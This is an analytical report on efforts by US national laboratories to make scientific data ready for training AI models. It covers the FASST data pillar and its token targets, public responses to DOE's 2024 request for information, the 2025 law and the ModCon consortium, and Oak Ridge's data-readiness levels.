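# AI-ready scientific data from US national laboratories: the FASST data pillar and what followed

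## National laboratory data and the efforts to organize them before 2024

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories, including Argonne near Chicago, Brookhaven on Long Island, Lawrence Berkeley in California and Jefferson Lab in Virginia. The laboratories do their own research and also run user facilities, where outside scientists can apply for time on X-ray light sources, particle accelerators, supercomputers and other machines too expensive for most universities. A visiting group may get a few days to take measurements at an instrument, then go home to analyse them.

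For several years DOE has wanted to train AI models on the data that machines at its national laboratories record. Data are "AI-ready" once someone has cleaned, structured, documented and licensed them so that a developer can train or test a model on them without further repair. Most laboratory data are not in that state. In 2024 DOE made AI-ready data the first pillar of a proposed initiative called FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology), but the problem and several attempts to solve it dated from years earlier.

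The laboratories produce many kinds of data. Light sources produce detector images, such as the pattern X-rays make after scattering off a crystal, and spectra, which plot intensity against energy. Collider detectors record electrical signals on huge numbers of channels, which software assembles into particle tracks. Supercomputers produce simulation data on climates, plasmas and molecules. Accelerators also log their magnet currents, beam positions and vacuum pressures around the clock.

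Data volumes are growing quickly. At Argonne, more than 5,000 researchers a year use the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray source whose recent upgrade made its beams up to 500 times brighter. The laboratory expects it to produce up to 100 times more data over the next decade, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's upgraded X-ray source being linked with nation's top supercomputers*. An Argonne scientist quoted in WTTW News' *Argonne National Laboratory's Advanced Photon Source Gets $815M Upgrade* put the output at "hundreds of petabytes a year", a spoken estimate to a local news station that is probably best read as an order of magnitude. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so even 200 petabytes a year would be about 380 gigabytes a minute.

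Brookhaven National Laboratory's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider smashed atomic nuclei together from 2000 until February 2026. In the last run, one detector, sPHENIX, took more than 200 petabytes of raw data, which exceeds all the collider's earlier raw datasets combined, according to the laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The laboratory's data centre, which also stores data from an experiment at CERN in Geneva, passed 300 petabytes in 2024 and now holds over 610.

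All the collider's data are stored on magnetic tape, and a robot mounts the right cartridge when a physicist requests it. This works much better for an archive than for model training, because some training methods read the whole dataset repeatedly, so the data must first be copied to faster storage. *Data and Models* (Fagnan, Nashed and colleagues, 2019), the report of a DOE roundtable, describes this problem and a worse one, which is that some instruments produce data too fast to store in full. Software at the detector then permanently compresses or rejects part of the stream, and anyone who trains on the remainder needs to know what was removed, since the selection can bias the result.

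### Why a stored file is not training data

GlueX, an experiment at Jefferson Lab, fires a beam of photons at a target and records the particles that come out. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) describes the path of its data from the detector to the finished analysis. The electronics first write raw signals in EVIO, the laboratory's own format. Reconstruction software then turns the signals into tracks and energy deposits and saves them in a second specialist format. The software needs a table that matches each electronics channel to a part of the detector, the calibration constants for that particular run, and the right software version and configuration. Analysts then filter the output for the reaction they are studying.

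Metadata and provenance would let someone unfamiliar with these files use them. Metadata are structured information about a dataset, such as the instrument, settings, units, date and owner. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to them. None of the formats in the GlueX chain embeds machine-readable provenance or dataset-level metadata, so a person has to open a file to learn what it contains. The nearest thing to a catalogue is the directory path, which encodes the run period, processing version and run number.

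The instrument settings are in a separate database that covers 57 types of run. Physicists use it to pick out production runs of acceptable quality. For the physics data, however, it holds only the number of files and the path of the last one, and it cannot be used to find where the files end up in mass storage. A developer who wanted only good runs could get a list of run numbers but would then need a colleague who knows the directories to locate the files.

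Real collision data also lack labels identifying the reaction that produced each event. Simulated events are the obvious substitute because a physicist chose the reaction in advance, but their records are loosely kept too. GlueX users set up the simulation environment by typing shell commands into a free-text comment field, and Panta and colleagues could not trace the production copy of the simulation manager to an identifiable release of its code.

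They think recording the missing uncertainties would be the most valuable fix. Information about how precisely the detector measures momentum or energy is scattered among experts' memories, the text of papers and constants in simulation code. Of 682 types of table in the calibration database, 43 have names that suggest resolution or efficiency, and most of those are used only for the simulation. Some published values are also out of date. The resolutions quoted for one calorimeter, for example, predate an upgrade that changed the detector. Human analysts can get the missing information from colleagues. Without it, an automated analysis will return numbers whose accuracy no one can defend.

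Panta and colleagues graded the GlueX data against FAIR, a set of principles from 2016 under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR allows restricted data, provided the access conditions are clear and there is a standard way to retrieve the data. GlueX fully met none of the fifteen sub-principles, partly met five and failed ten. These are expert judgments that nobody has replicated, though the graders work at the laboratory and had no obvious reason to be harsh. Because a dataset can formally satisfy FAIR while its critical fields are empty, Panta and colleagues treat AI-readiness as a second test that comes after FAIR.

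Data losses are worse at light sources, which host thousands of short visits, than at GlueX, which has a standing collaboration with its own experts. In angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy (ARPES), a technique common at light sources, researchers shine light on a crystal and measure the energy and direction of the electrons it knocks out. The same material can give noticeably different spectra depending on the instrument, the spot on the sample and the time since the crystal was cleaved. *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four decades of such spectra, many stored on ageing local disks in formats that only obsolete software can read. Groups publish the measurements that worked but rarely preserve the failed or ambiguous ones, from which a model could learn what a bad sample looks like.

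It is also unclear who owns the data. The visiting scientist, their home institution, the funder and the facility may all have a claim, and Shen and colleagues advise any future archive not to assume that the person depositing a dataset owns it.

Jefferson Lab can repair much of the GlueX data by linking records it already has, and it has begun to do so with a prototype that registers each file in a catalogue as the detector writes it. But if a visiting group never recorded a sample's history, cleaning the data later can't recover that information.

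Physicists coped with all of this for years because each group cleaned its own data for its own small model. Foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, need far more data than one group can clean by hand. Developers measure training data in tokens, the units into which they split it before training. A token of text is about four characters. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides from Argonne in May 2024, Rick Stevens put the training data for GPT-4 and Llama 3, two leading language models of the time, at roughly 15 trillion tokens each.

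Text is routinely split into units for AI models, but researchers have not settled what the unit should be for a diffraction image or a particle shower. Fagnan and colleagues warned that AI tools are sensitive to how researchers sample, average and arrange the data. Ana Kupresanin, who directs the Scientific Data Division at Berkeley Lab, says that scientific data "are not generic inputs to AI" and that their use depends on how they were produced, under what assumptions and with what uncertainty.

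### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is DOE officials' favourite example of what can happen when a field organizes its data. The archive, begun at Brookhaven in 1971, collects three-dimensional protein structures determined by experiment, many of them at light sources. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its structure-prediction model, largely on these structures, along with some of the model's own predictions.

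Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission, the department's AI programme since November 2025. The Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil* reports his account that scientists took 50 years to catalogue 200,000 protein structures and that AlphaFold then predicted 200 million within two years. Gil would consider the mission a success if it produced 50 to 100 comparable breakthroughs across the sciences in three to five years.

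The archive had advantages that most facility data lack. A protein structure can be recorded as a list of atoms and their coordinates, so the field could agree on one format. Journals and funders came to require a deposit before publication, so the archive did not depend on voluntary contributions. Curators checked entries for decades. Each entry also pairs a protein's sequence with the shape it folds into, so the data were already labelled for training a model to predict shape from sequence.

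Photoemission has almost none of this, and Shen and colleagues want to build a comparable archive for it. They acknowledge that photoemission spectra have no equally universal representation, because the signal is hard to separate from the experimental conditions. A photoemission archive would have to keep the original data as well as the processed results, whereas earlier structural databases could rely on processed results alone. Data deposit is also inconsistent. By their account, experimental condensed-matter physicists respond to journals' and funders' data rules case by case. The GlueX experiment has careful calibration and formal file formats, but it applies no community metadata standard, and outsiders need collaboration membership, a laboratory account and expert help to reuse its data.

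Shen and colleagues also point out that structural biologists created the Protein Data Bank as a durable shared record, decades before AlphaFold used it. Gil's timetable of three to five years is plausible for the modelling, but assembling the protein data took fifty years, and similar work has barely begun for many facility techniques.

### Attempts from 2013 to 2023

DOE's Office of Science, which funds most of the user facilities, held a one-day roundtable on data for AI on 5 June 2019. The 35 participants were experts from 12 national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They started from the premise that much scientific data is poorly suited to AI and that most of the data from the Office's research never reaches an AI application.

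Fagnan and colleagues report that the participants proposed three priorities for DOE. The first was to publish benchmark datasets, because they argued that ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, had set off the deep-learning boom. The second was to build services that let simulation, analysis and AI run together anywhere from the detector to the supercomputer. The third was to track which models work on which data and tasks, since choosing a model was still largely educated trial and error.

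The prerequisites they listed look more important in hindsight. They wanted data specialists on experimental teams from the design stage, formal credit for people who curate datasets, and instruments that capture metadata automatically, as a phone does when it attaches more than 460 tags to a photograph. They also wanted a rule for which data to keep. A laboratory might delete simulation output if rerunning the program costs less than storing the result, but it should preserve observations that nobody can repeat. They asked the Office of Science for guidance on data ownership.

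The report included no cost estimate for any of this. Jefferson Lab was one of the 12 laboratories represented at the roundtable, and seven years later Panta and colleagues found that it had most of the gaps the roundtable had described.

In 2020 DOE awarded about $8.5 million for research on FAIR data and models. One of the funded groups published a documented dataset of Higgs boson decays in 2022, which Panta and colleagues cite as an example of FAIR and AI-ready data in particle physics. Awards of this size could produce worked examples but were too small to noticeably reduce the backlog.

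The Office of Science also designated a few existing repositories as Public Reusable Research (PuRe) Data Resources, which commits them to standards of data management and public access. One is the Materials Project, a Berkeley Lab database of computed material properties. Stevens lists a foundation model for atomistic chemistry, MACE-MP0, that was trained on its data. But those data are calculations, which have a uniform format and known inputs. The designation did little to organize the measurements at the user facilities.

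Meanwhile DOE was planning on a much larger scale. Stevens counts more than 1,300 researchers in the consultations behind two laboratory reports. The first, *AI for Science*, came out in 2020. That year, a separate report from the Office of Science's advisory committee on computing recommended a major DOE programme of AI for science. The laboratories' second report, on AI for science, energy and security, followed in May 2023 after a round of workshops in 2022. It built its case around six uses of AI, including autonomous laboratories, fast substitutes for simulations, and foundation models for scientific knowledge, but data preparation was not one of the six. The report contributed to data work mostly indirectly, because a department that wanted foundation models would need training sets drawn from whole fields, and the roundtable's benchmarks would no longer be enough.

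The Integrated Research Infrastructure programme, for which DOE published an architecture blueprint in 2023, links instruments to supercomputers so that scientists can analyse data while an experiment is still running. Nicholas Schwarz, who leads a computing group at the Advanced Photon Source, says in Argonne National Laboratory's account that "you can't tell a material to stop cracking" until someone has inspected the data. In one type of experiment there, which tracks how materials change at the nanoscale, software now automatically sends measurements to Argonne's Polaris supercomputer and returns results in near-real time. The team is extending the method to machines at Oak Ridge and Berkeley.

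This is progress on speed, but faster delivery does not make a file better documented. In *Scientific Computing Strategy Developments at the Upgraded Advanced Photon Source*, Schwarz (2026) told a September conference that the facility must still turn these tools into reliable infrastructure, with stronger automation and monitoring.

The High Performance Data Facility is the most expensive and slowest of these efforts. A DOE advisory committee identified the need for it in 2013, the department formally approved that need in 2020, and in 2023 it chose Jefferson Lab to lead the project with Berkeley Lab as partner, according to AIP's *Jefferson Lab to Lead DOE High Performance Data Facility*. The two laboratories will host a central hub connected to smaller "spokes" at other sites. The project will cost $300 million to $500 million and is needed to handle the volume of streaming data from upgraded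 facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *High Performance Data Facility (HPDF) Project*. *High Performance Data Facility* (2024), a status presentation, also lists data curation among the hub's planned tasks, which would make the hub more relevant to AI-ready data than a site that only stores data.

By the end of 2023 the project had a host and a partner but no building. Jefferson Lab broke ground on a $49 million data centre for it on 12 June 2026. The facility should be operating by 2030 (Janney, 2026, *Jefferson Lab breaks ground on $49M data center*), 17 years after the committee first asked for it. In March 2026, before construction began, the Department of Energy described the project's designers as focusing their design and an early-access system on the data services of the American Science Cloud, a newer shared platform that builds on the Integrated Research Infrastructure.

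## The FASST data pillar and its request for information, 2024 to early 2025

DOE published its roadmap for FASST on 16 July 2024. Under the data pillar, it promised to build the world's largest high-quality repository of AI-ready datasets, both classified and unclassified. Partners in government, industry and the scientific community would use the datasets to train, test and validate models, according to a DOE fact sheet that Utility Dive described. The user facilities would supply the data, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024). The other three pillars were AI supercomputers, trustworthy models for science, and applications of those models. They depended on the data because DOE meant to train the models on the repository, using the supercomputers, and then adapt them for particular jobs.

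### A thousand trillion tokens

Seven weeks earlier, on 29 May, Rick Stevens had told DOE's advisory committee on computing how much data the planners had in mind. Stevens gave a target of 1,000 trillion tokens over five years, with 100 trillion in the first few. He called the plan a sketch, and one slide has a question mark after the total. He divided it among fifteen fields:

| Trillions of tokens per field | Fields |
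|---|---|
| 100 | Accelerators, cosmology, fusion energy, manufacturing, reactors |
| 90 | Climate |
| 80 | Nuclear physics, particle physics |
| 63 | Energy systems |
| 60 | Materials |
| 42 | Mathematics |
| 35 | Biology, chemistry |
| 12 | Supercomputing codes |
| 3 | Computer science |

The fields add up to exactly 1,000, and five entries of 100 make up half of that, so the figures look more like a round total divided among fields than an inventory of files. Some entries are also hard to account for with existing data. Forty-two trillion tokens of mathematics is nearly three times the whole training set Stevens gives for Llama 3. Mathematicians have surely not written that much, so machines would have to generate most of it. His plans for the later years include partnerships with industry on synthetic data.

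The following calculations use Stevens's figures but are not his own. A thousand trillion tokens is about 67 times the 15 trillion he gives for Llama 3. He put DOE's scientific data at "many 100's of petabytes". If we assume 300 petabytes, or 3 × 10^17 bytes, dividing by 10^15 tokens gives 300 bytes of raw data per token, compared with about four for English text. That assumption is probably low, since Brookhaven's data centre alone held that much in 2024, and a larger archive would mean more bytes per token.

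At four bytes per token, 300 petabytes would yield 75,000 trillion tokens, 75 times the target, so the planners can't have meant to use the whole archive in raw form. They could select a little over 1% of it or compress it so that each token represented far more raw data, and they would probably have done some of both. A reduction that suits one analysis may discard what another needs, so whoever prepares the training set has to decide which analyses matter.

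Tokens are also a doubtful way to measure this kind of data, because a laboratory under pressure to meet a token target could do so without preparing data from more experiments. A common method cuts each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, at one byte per pixel, is 256 bytes, which is close to the 300 above. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the same image gives four times as many tokens but contains no more information. Token counts for simulations are even easier to inflate, because a programmer can save more time steps, each nearly identical to the last, or rerun the program on a finer grid.

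Token counts are a more useful measure for text than for other data, since developers split text in broadly similar ways and know roughly how a language model improves with more of it. Stevens noted that other kinds of model scale differently. The comparison with Llama 3 therefore shows the project's ambition but is little guide to how capable the resulting models would be. The targets for each field also don't track scientific value. Biology, the field of the Protein Data Bank, gets about a third as many tokens as manufacturing.

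### The obstacles the planners named

Stevens warned the committee that data preparation would slow all of FASST if the data effort did not produce tokens on schedule. The plan was to train about ten frontier models a year. DOE would have to order the computers well in advance, and they would lose value during any delay in the training data.

His yearly milestones don't fully reflect this warning. Between fiscal years 2026 and 2030, computing was to grow from 20 to 1,000 "AI exaflops" (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second) and the number of foundation models trained from three to twelve. Each year's data milestone is only a "suite of curated datasets", with no size or number. If the "first few years" were three, the laboratories would have to go from about 33 trillion tokens a year in those years to 450 trillion a year in the last two to meet the five-year target.

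He also described the work as labour-intensive and inference-intensive (inference means running models that are already trained), so the planners presumably expected AI to do part of the preparation. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (2025) lists the usual steps as cleaning (removing faulty readings), normalization (putting measurements on a common scale), labelling (marking what each example shows), feature engineering (computing the quantities a model should learn from) and format conversion (writing the result in a format that can be read quickly during training). The steps vary by field, so a team that has prepared climate simulations can't simply repeat the same steps for X-ray images.

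Stevens estimated that FASST would need about 2,000 additional full-time positions to develop and evaluate models and reorganize data, according to a remark quoted in the Software & Information Industry Association's comments to DOE (SIIA, 2024). He gave no separate figure for data staff, although he expected data to determine how fast the work progressed.

The last obstacle he named was agreement among the laboratories. He wanted common data APIs, which are rules that let one program request data from another, but he didn't want to lose time on "unneeded" software and standards. This worry is reasonable, since agreeing on standards can easily take longer than a five-year programme. But an API can only deliver what somebody has recorded. At GlueX, a well-designed API would find the right file but couldn't report how precisely the detector measured energy, because that wasn't recorded. The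 laboratories needed some standard for what to record, and the hard part was deciding how much it should cover.

### What DOE asked, and who answered

On 12 September 2024 DOE issued a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks for public comments before it designs a programme. The Department of Energy (2024) asked sixteen questions, four of them about data, and requested e-mailed replies of up to 15 pages by 11 November. The notice listed no public docket, so most of the publicly available replies are ones that respondents chose to post. These probably over-represent advocacy groups and associations, because companies hoping to sell to FASST had less reason to publish their replies.

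Data got limited attention in the published replies. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) addresses two of the questions on models and none on data. *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* (Lockwood, 2024), a personal response from a former DOE laboratory employee who now works in the AI infrastructure industry, leaves the data heading blank.

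#### Governance and the risks of opening data

In its request for information, DOE asked what governance practices, risks and opportunities it should consider, particularly in opening scientific corpora. DOE can't recall a dataset once people have downloaded it, but few people outside the laboratories benefit if it keeps the dataset closed. Mozilla (2024) wanted FASST to make its work public by default, including openly accessible unclassified datasets. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), also favoured openness but asked for clear guidelines on sensitive data, without proposing what they should cover.

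The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed sharing most biological data openly and restricting data that meet two conditions (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024, *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*). The data must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic or be modified to cause one. They must also bear on a dangerous property, such as how the pathogen spreads, how it evades immunity or medicines, or how an order for its DNA could get past a supplier's screening. DOE would secure these data, and researchers could apply for access if they could show a legitimate need.

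They derived the rule by starting with the outcomes they wanted to prevent, then identifying the AI capabilities that would enable those outcomes and the data that would produce those capabilities. The rule is the most usable answer to the question because a curator could apply it to a dataset. However, it covers only biology, and they acknowledge that their list of dangerous properties is incomplete. None of the published replies contains a comparable test for reactor or nuclear physics data, for which Stevens had tentatively planned 180 trillion tokens.

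Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins group disagree most clearly about models. Mozilla wanted DOE to release its models as open source, ideally with their training data. Hanke and colleagues wanted DOE to withhold the weights of any model that someone could fine-tune on the restricted data to reach pandemic-level capabilities. In their view, DOE can't set the rules for data and models separately, because an open model may become dangerous when someone else supplies the missing data.

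SIIA instead proposed leaving sensitive data in place. It recommended privacy-enhancing technologies, which protect data while a program is using them. With these, a developer can train a model on datasets at several sites without copying them to one place, and the owners keep control. SIIA also noted that a trained model encodes some of its training data, which an attacker may be able to extract.

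This would help protect commercial secrets and personal records. It would do much less to address the Johns Hopkins concern, because a model trained on pathogen data under perfect privacy would still have learned about pathogens. It is also hard to reconcile with the plan for one large repository. SIIA's nearly 400 members include software and data analytics companies, some of which could expect to sell such tools.

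#### What to tokenize first

Labour was scarce, so it mattered which data DOE prepared first. It could start with simulations, which are easier to prepare, or with measurements, which nobody else has. DOE asked which scientific and energy data to prioritize for "large-scale tokenization", but none of the published replies ranks the options. Mozilla came closest in its answer to another question, where it urged DOE to collect and release data where it is "uniquely positioned". It gave data from government laboratories, weather data and materials science as examples, but that list is too broad to show a team where to start.

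In his answer about applications, Lockwood argued that DOE's experts confused two kinds of model. In presentations, they promised science models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), then cited successes with models that had a few billion parameters and took a couple of hours to train. "The two have little overlap," he wrote, and he asked DOE to say which it wanted.

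The answer would largely determine the data work. A trillion-parameter model needs an enormous mixed corpus, so a token target makes some sense. For a small model of one technique, a single well-documented dataset may be enough, and the priority should go to fields with good labels and a clear prediction task. The Senate bill to authorize FASST set the threshold for a "foundation model" at tens of billions of parameters, so the successful small models Lockwood described wouldn't have qualified. Lockwood was also dissatisfied with the data pillar's term "AI-ready", which he followed with "whatever that means" in his notes on FASST.

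#### Outside partners with data

DOE also asked which other organizations had relevant data. Laboratory data alone would not be enough for the plan, because Stevens's list of text sources includes scientific journals, news, law and medical literature, much of which belongs to others. Partnerships would bring in material that DOE lacked, but DOE would have to negotiate licences and accept the owners' restrictions.

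Among these respondents, only ASHRAE, the society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, gave a direct answer. Knight (2024), in *Response to DOE RFI on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*, recommended the society's own committees on data centres, which maintain an energy standard and temperature guidelines for such buildings. This expertise could help DOE when it builds computing facilities, but it isn't a training dataset. Mozilla suggested helping small research institutions that have a unique dataset but no AI developers of their own. SIIA was well placed to discuss access to journals because it represents academic and scientific publishers, among others, but neither of its two recommendations on data covers the subject.

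#### Tools to invest in

DOE's remaining data question was whether to build its own tools and technologies, as laboratories have often done, or adopt commercial ones, and how much to standardize before starting. SIIA wanted standards that let data from different laboratories work together, and it called the difficulty of combining such data a significant barrier to new foundation models. Drawing on the laboratories' 2023 report, it attributed the difficulty to causes including different data management at each facility, ad hoc practices within fields, and the cost of meeting the FAIR principles. It recommended a mix of commercial clouds and DOE's own machines, connected through open interfaces.

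Stevens would have agreed about the interfaces but was more wary of standards. Lockwood, who worked in the commercial computing industry, wanted DOE to adapt to industry instead of building parallel systems. His personal estimate was that at least 75% of the software for a national system like the Integrated Research Infrastructure already existed in commercial computing. That estimate concerns functions such as logging in and scheduling work across sites. Commercial software is much less likely to support the metadata that a photoemission spectrum needs.

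Mozilla proposed a policy under which DOE, the projects it funds and its vendors would all make their data open access. The 2019 roundtable had proposed instruments that record their own metadata, but none of these responses does.

### How FASST ended

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize FASST on 10 July 2024, six days before the roadmap. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), made the "aggregation, curation, and distribution of AI training datasets" the programme's first component. It directed DOE to assemble large-scale training data, plan for the secure use of classified data, and work with outside owners of critical datasets.

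The original text authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. It reserved at least a tenth of the money for education and training and at least $30 million a year for each of eight or more AI centres, but no fixed share for data. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation. The version the committee reported on 21 November removed the $2.4 billion and specified no other sum for FASST. It kept the data provisions, with more emphasis on security, and added synthetic data to the material DOE should collect. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

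In December 2024, DOE reopened the RFI until 17 February 2025. Its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) cites "overwhelming public interest" and several requests for an extension. The new deadline fell four weeks after President Trump took office, so mostly new officials would act on the responses. FASST, which had never received its own funding, lapsed after the change of administration, and Lockwood records the Genesis Mission as its replacement.

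DOE doesn't appear to have published the responses or a summary of them, although it had reserved the right to disclose them. FASST's old web address now leads to DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?*, a general page about the department's AI work that mentions neither FASST nor the RFI. Without the responses, nobody outside the department can tell whether a laboratory or company provided the ranked list of datasets DOE had asked for, or whether any of the advice influenced what came later. DOE next asked for advice on curating laboratory data in November 2025, in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*.

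## The 2025 law, the Genesis order and a method for grading data

Congress had made part of the data pillar a legal duty by the time DOE asked for advice again in November 2025. President Trump signed Public Law 119-21, a large tax and spending act, on 4 July 2025. Its section 50404 requires the Secretary of Energy to have the national laboratories work with US industry to curate DOE's scientific data, according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*. The data must be "structured, cleaned, and preprocessed" to suit AI models. The Secretary must also begin "seed efforts" for self-improving AI models that use the data, though the section doesn't define "self-improving".

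Congress appropriated $150 million for this, available until 30 September 2026. The original Senate bill on FASST would have authorized 16 times as much for a single year, but FASST never received an appropriation. The American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, FYI, linked the money to FASST and described its main use as cleaning and preprocessing data. The section itself doesn't divide the sum between data and models.

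Section 50404 is narrower than FASST in some ways and vaguer in others. It doesn't mention classified data or the repository that FASST had promised, and it sets no minimum amount of data to prepare. Its three verbs cover processing but not documentation or licensing, so DOE could arguably comply with a well-formatted dataset that outsiders can't interpret. DOE must provide the models to the scientific community through an "American science cloud", but the section doesn't require it to share the curated data.

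### A broker between model builders and instruments

Seven weeks later, on 22 August, DOE invited its laboratories to set up the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon. DOE offered one award of up to $30 million over two years and gave applicants 24 days to respond. Companies would mostly join later, in public-private teams that would each build a model for an area of science, according to DOE's *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025).

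The consortium's Data Broker and Standards team had to establish, maintain and enforce common standards for scientific data used in AI, and to match what model builders need with what instruments can produce. For example, if a team building a battery model needed X-ray measurements of electrodes with the state of charge recorded each time, the brokers would know which facilities could supply them. They would assess both the model team's proposal and the facility's offer before advising DOE's funding offices. The brokers probably enforce standards mainly through that advice, since they don't run the instruments.

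DOE expected the curation and generation of data to be "driven by the requirements of the AI model teams". FASST's planners had instead started with the data, with token targets for whole fields and a repository that models would use later.

Starting from the model has clear advantages when expert labour is scarce, because curators work on data that somebody will use, and that user is likely to notice mistakes. The right preparation also depends on the purpose, so Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues ask "data readiness for what?" in *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (2026).

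The argument for preparing whole repositories is that the data may have uses nobody has thought of yet. The Protein Data Bank, for example, was not set up in 1971 at the request of a model team. If curation depends on such requests, a field without a model team may get none. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that each new AI application often repeats much the same preparation. They also warn that differences in how each field normalized its data carry over unnoticed into a model trained across several fields.

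The most urgent reason to start work before model teams ask for data is that nobody can recover a sample's history later if the experimenters didn't record it. It would make sense for facilities to record metadata for every experiment and leave most of the expensive processing until a model team asks for it. DOE's call is compatible with this, because shared work such as standards was to begin before DOE chose any model teams.

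### Five levels and five stages

Brokers also need a way to tell how far a dataset is from being usable. Wesley Brewer and six colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had proposed one in July 2025, in *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale*. They interviewed scientists at the laboratory and compared workflows in climate science, fusion, materials, and biology and health. From these they derived five stages of processing:

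- Ingest: collect the raw data from an instrument, simulation or archive and put them in a standard format.
- Preprocess: align the data in space and time, for example by putting climate variables on the same grid.
- Transform: normalize the values, add labels and anonymize any personal records.
- Structure: extract features and arrange them in a fixed layout, such as a time series or a graph of atoms.
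- Shard: divide the data into training, validation and test sets, then cut them into binary files that many processors can read at once.

They combined the stages with five readiness levels in a matrix, condensed here:

| Level | Ingest | Preprocess | Transform | Structure | Shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw | First acquisition | | | | |
| 2. Cleaned | Validated, in standard formats | First alignment | | | |
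| 3. Labelled | Richer metadata | Refined alignment, standard grids | First normalization or anonymization, basic labels | | |
| 4. Feature-engineered | Optimized for high volume | Alignment fully standardized | Normalization or anonymization final, full labels | Features extracted | |
| 5. Fully AI-ready | Automated | Automated | Automated and audited | Automated and validated | Split and sharded |

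A raw dataset is the unprocessed output of an instrument or simulation. At each higher level, the team starts one more stage and must do the earlier ones better. A dataset at level 3, for example, has basic labels and standard grids, but nobody has yet extracted its features. The top level requires automation, so a small dataset that an expert prepared well by hand would not qualify. That requirement is reasonable for a light source that produces new data every day, but less so for a finished archive.

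Brewer and colleagues give an example from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A tokamak is a fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma in a ring. DIII-D runs in short pulses called shots, and researchers use its data to train models that predict disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the plasma. The data preparation fits the five stages roughly as follows.

1. To ingest the data, a program extracts the sensor records shot by shot from MDSplus, the data system that many fusion experiments use.
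2. In preprocessing, it slices the fast sensor streams into fixed time windows, so that readings from different instruments cover the same moments.
3. In the transform stage, it normalizes the signals so that shots are comparable. The labels would state whether and when each plasma collapsed, but fusion data often have few labels.
4. To structure the data, it computes features such as how quickly coil voltages and plasma currents are changing, and combines the results from many shots.
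5. Finally, it shards everything into TFRecords, a binary format for training models.

Assigning work to stages is partly a matter of interpretation, because the Oak Ridge researchers summarize fusion workflows in four steps: extract, align, normalize and shard. They also place some work inconsistently. For example, they put the regridding of climate data under "transform" in the text but under "preprocess" in the matrix. Two people grading the same dataset could therefore easily disagree.

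Most of the difficult decisions remain specific to fusion. A physicist has to choose the length of the time window, decide which rates of change might warn of a disruption, and reconcile readings from instruments that sample at different speeds. Climate scientists instead have to choose a grid, and materials scientists have to represent atoms and bonds as a graph. A 2019 DOE workshop found that fusion scientists spent more than 70% of their time curating data. Common templates could save them time on file handling, but probably not on physics.

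### What a readiness level doesn't measure

The framework doesn't measure whether training on the data improves a model. The Oak Ridge researchers didn't, for instance, train the same model on level 3 and level 5 versions of one dataset and compare the results. They call the matrix conceptual and say it needs validation. They also list data quality, including noise and uneven coverage, as a challenge "not deeply explored here". A broker can therefore learn from a level how much processing a team has done, but a dataset full of wrong labels could still reach level 5.

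None of the cells mentions measurement uncertainty, the most valuable missing information at GlueX. Panta and colleagues say no accepted standard defines when a dataset is AI-ready, and they propose a broader test with 26 criteria in seven categories. Besides structure, these cover quality, understandability, scientific value, bias, governance and validation for a particular application. *SciHorizon-DataEVA* (2026) describes an alternative in which AI agents choose and run the checks that suit each dataset. The checks cover four dimensions: trustworthy governance, data quality, compatibility with AI, and adaptability to scientific use. Either approach would give a model builder more information than a single level, but would take more work to apply.

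The sequence of levels also fits some foundation models badly. Many of these models learn useful features from unlabelled data by predicting parts that the developer has hidden. A huge, well-documented archive of unlabelled images might be excellent training material and still not reach level 3.

The order of the stages creates another risk, because normalization comes in the third stage and the division into training and test sets comes in the fifth. A team that follows the order literally would calculate averages from all the data, including the test set, and use them to scale the training set. Information about the test set would leak into training, and the model could look better than it is. Wilkinson and colleagues list this among the mistakes that AI coding agents tend to make when they prepare data without guidance.

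At Oak Ridge, they turned the framework into software called REDI, which runs the five stages automatically and grades the result. They tested it on climate, protein, materials and fusion data and compared the output with reference datasets from experts in each field. This is good evidence that software can reproduce an expert's preparation, at least where the expert has already worked out the steps. The tests don't establish that data graded at a higher level leads to a better model. The fusion data also came from XGC1, a plasma simulation code, so that test didn't have to deal with the noisy sensors and missing labels of a real machine.

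### The November questions and the Genesis order

In its November 2025 request for information, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked how it could best "prepare and curate scientific data at scale" from existing datasets, and how to build and maintain repositories that are FAIR and AI-ready. In its 2024 request, DOE had asked which data to tokenize first. The new request doesn't mention tokens and puts more emphasis on upkeep and on who holds the data. DOE asked respondents to compare central repositories with federated ones, in which separate owners keep their data but make them accessible through common rules. It also asked how model development could drive curation, and how developers could train on sensitive or proprietary data without exposing them, which SIIA had recommended a year earlier.

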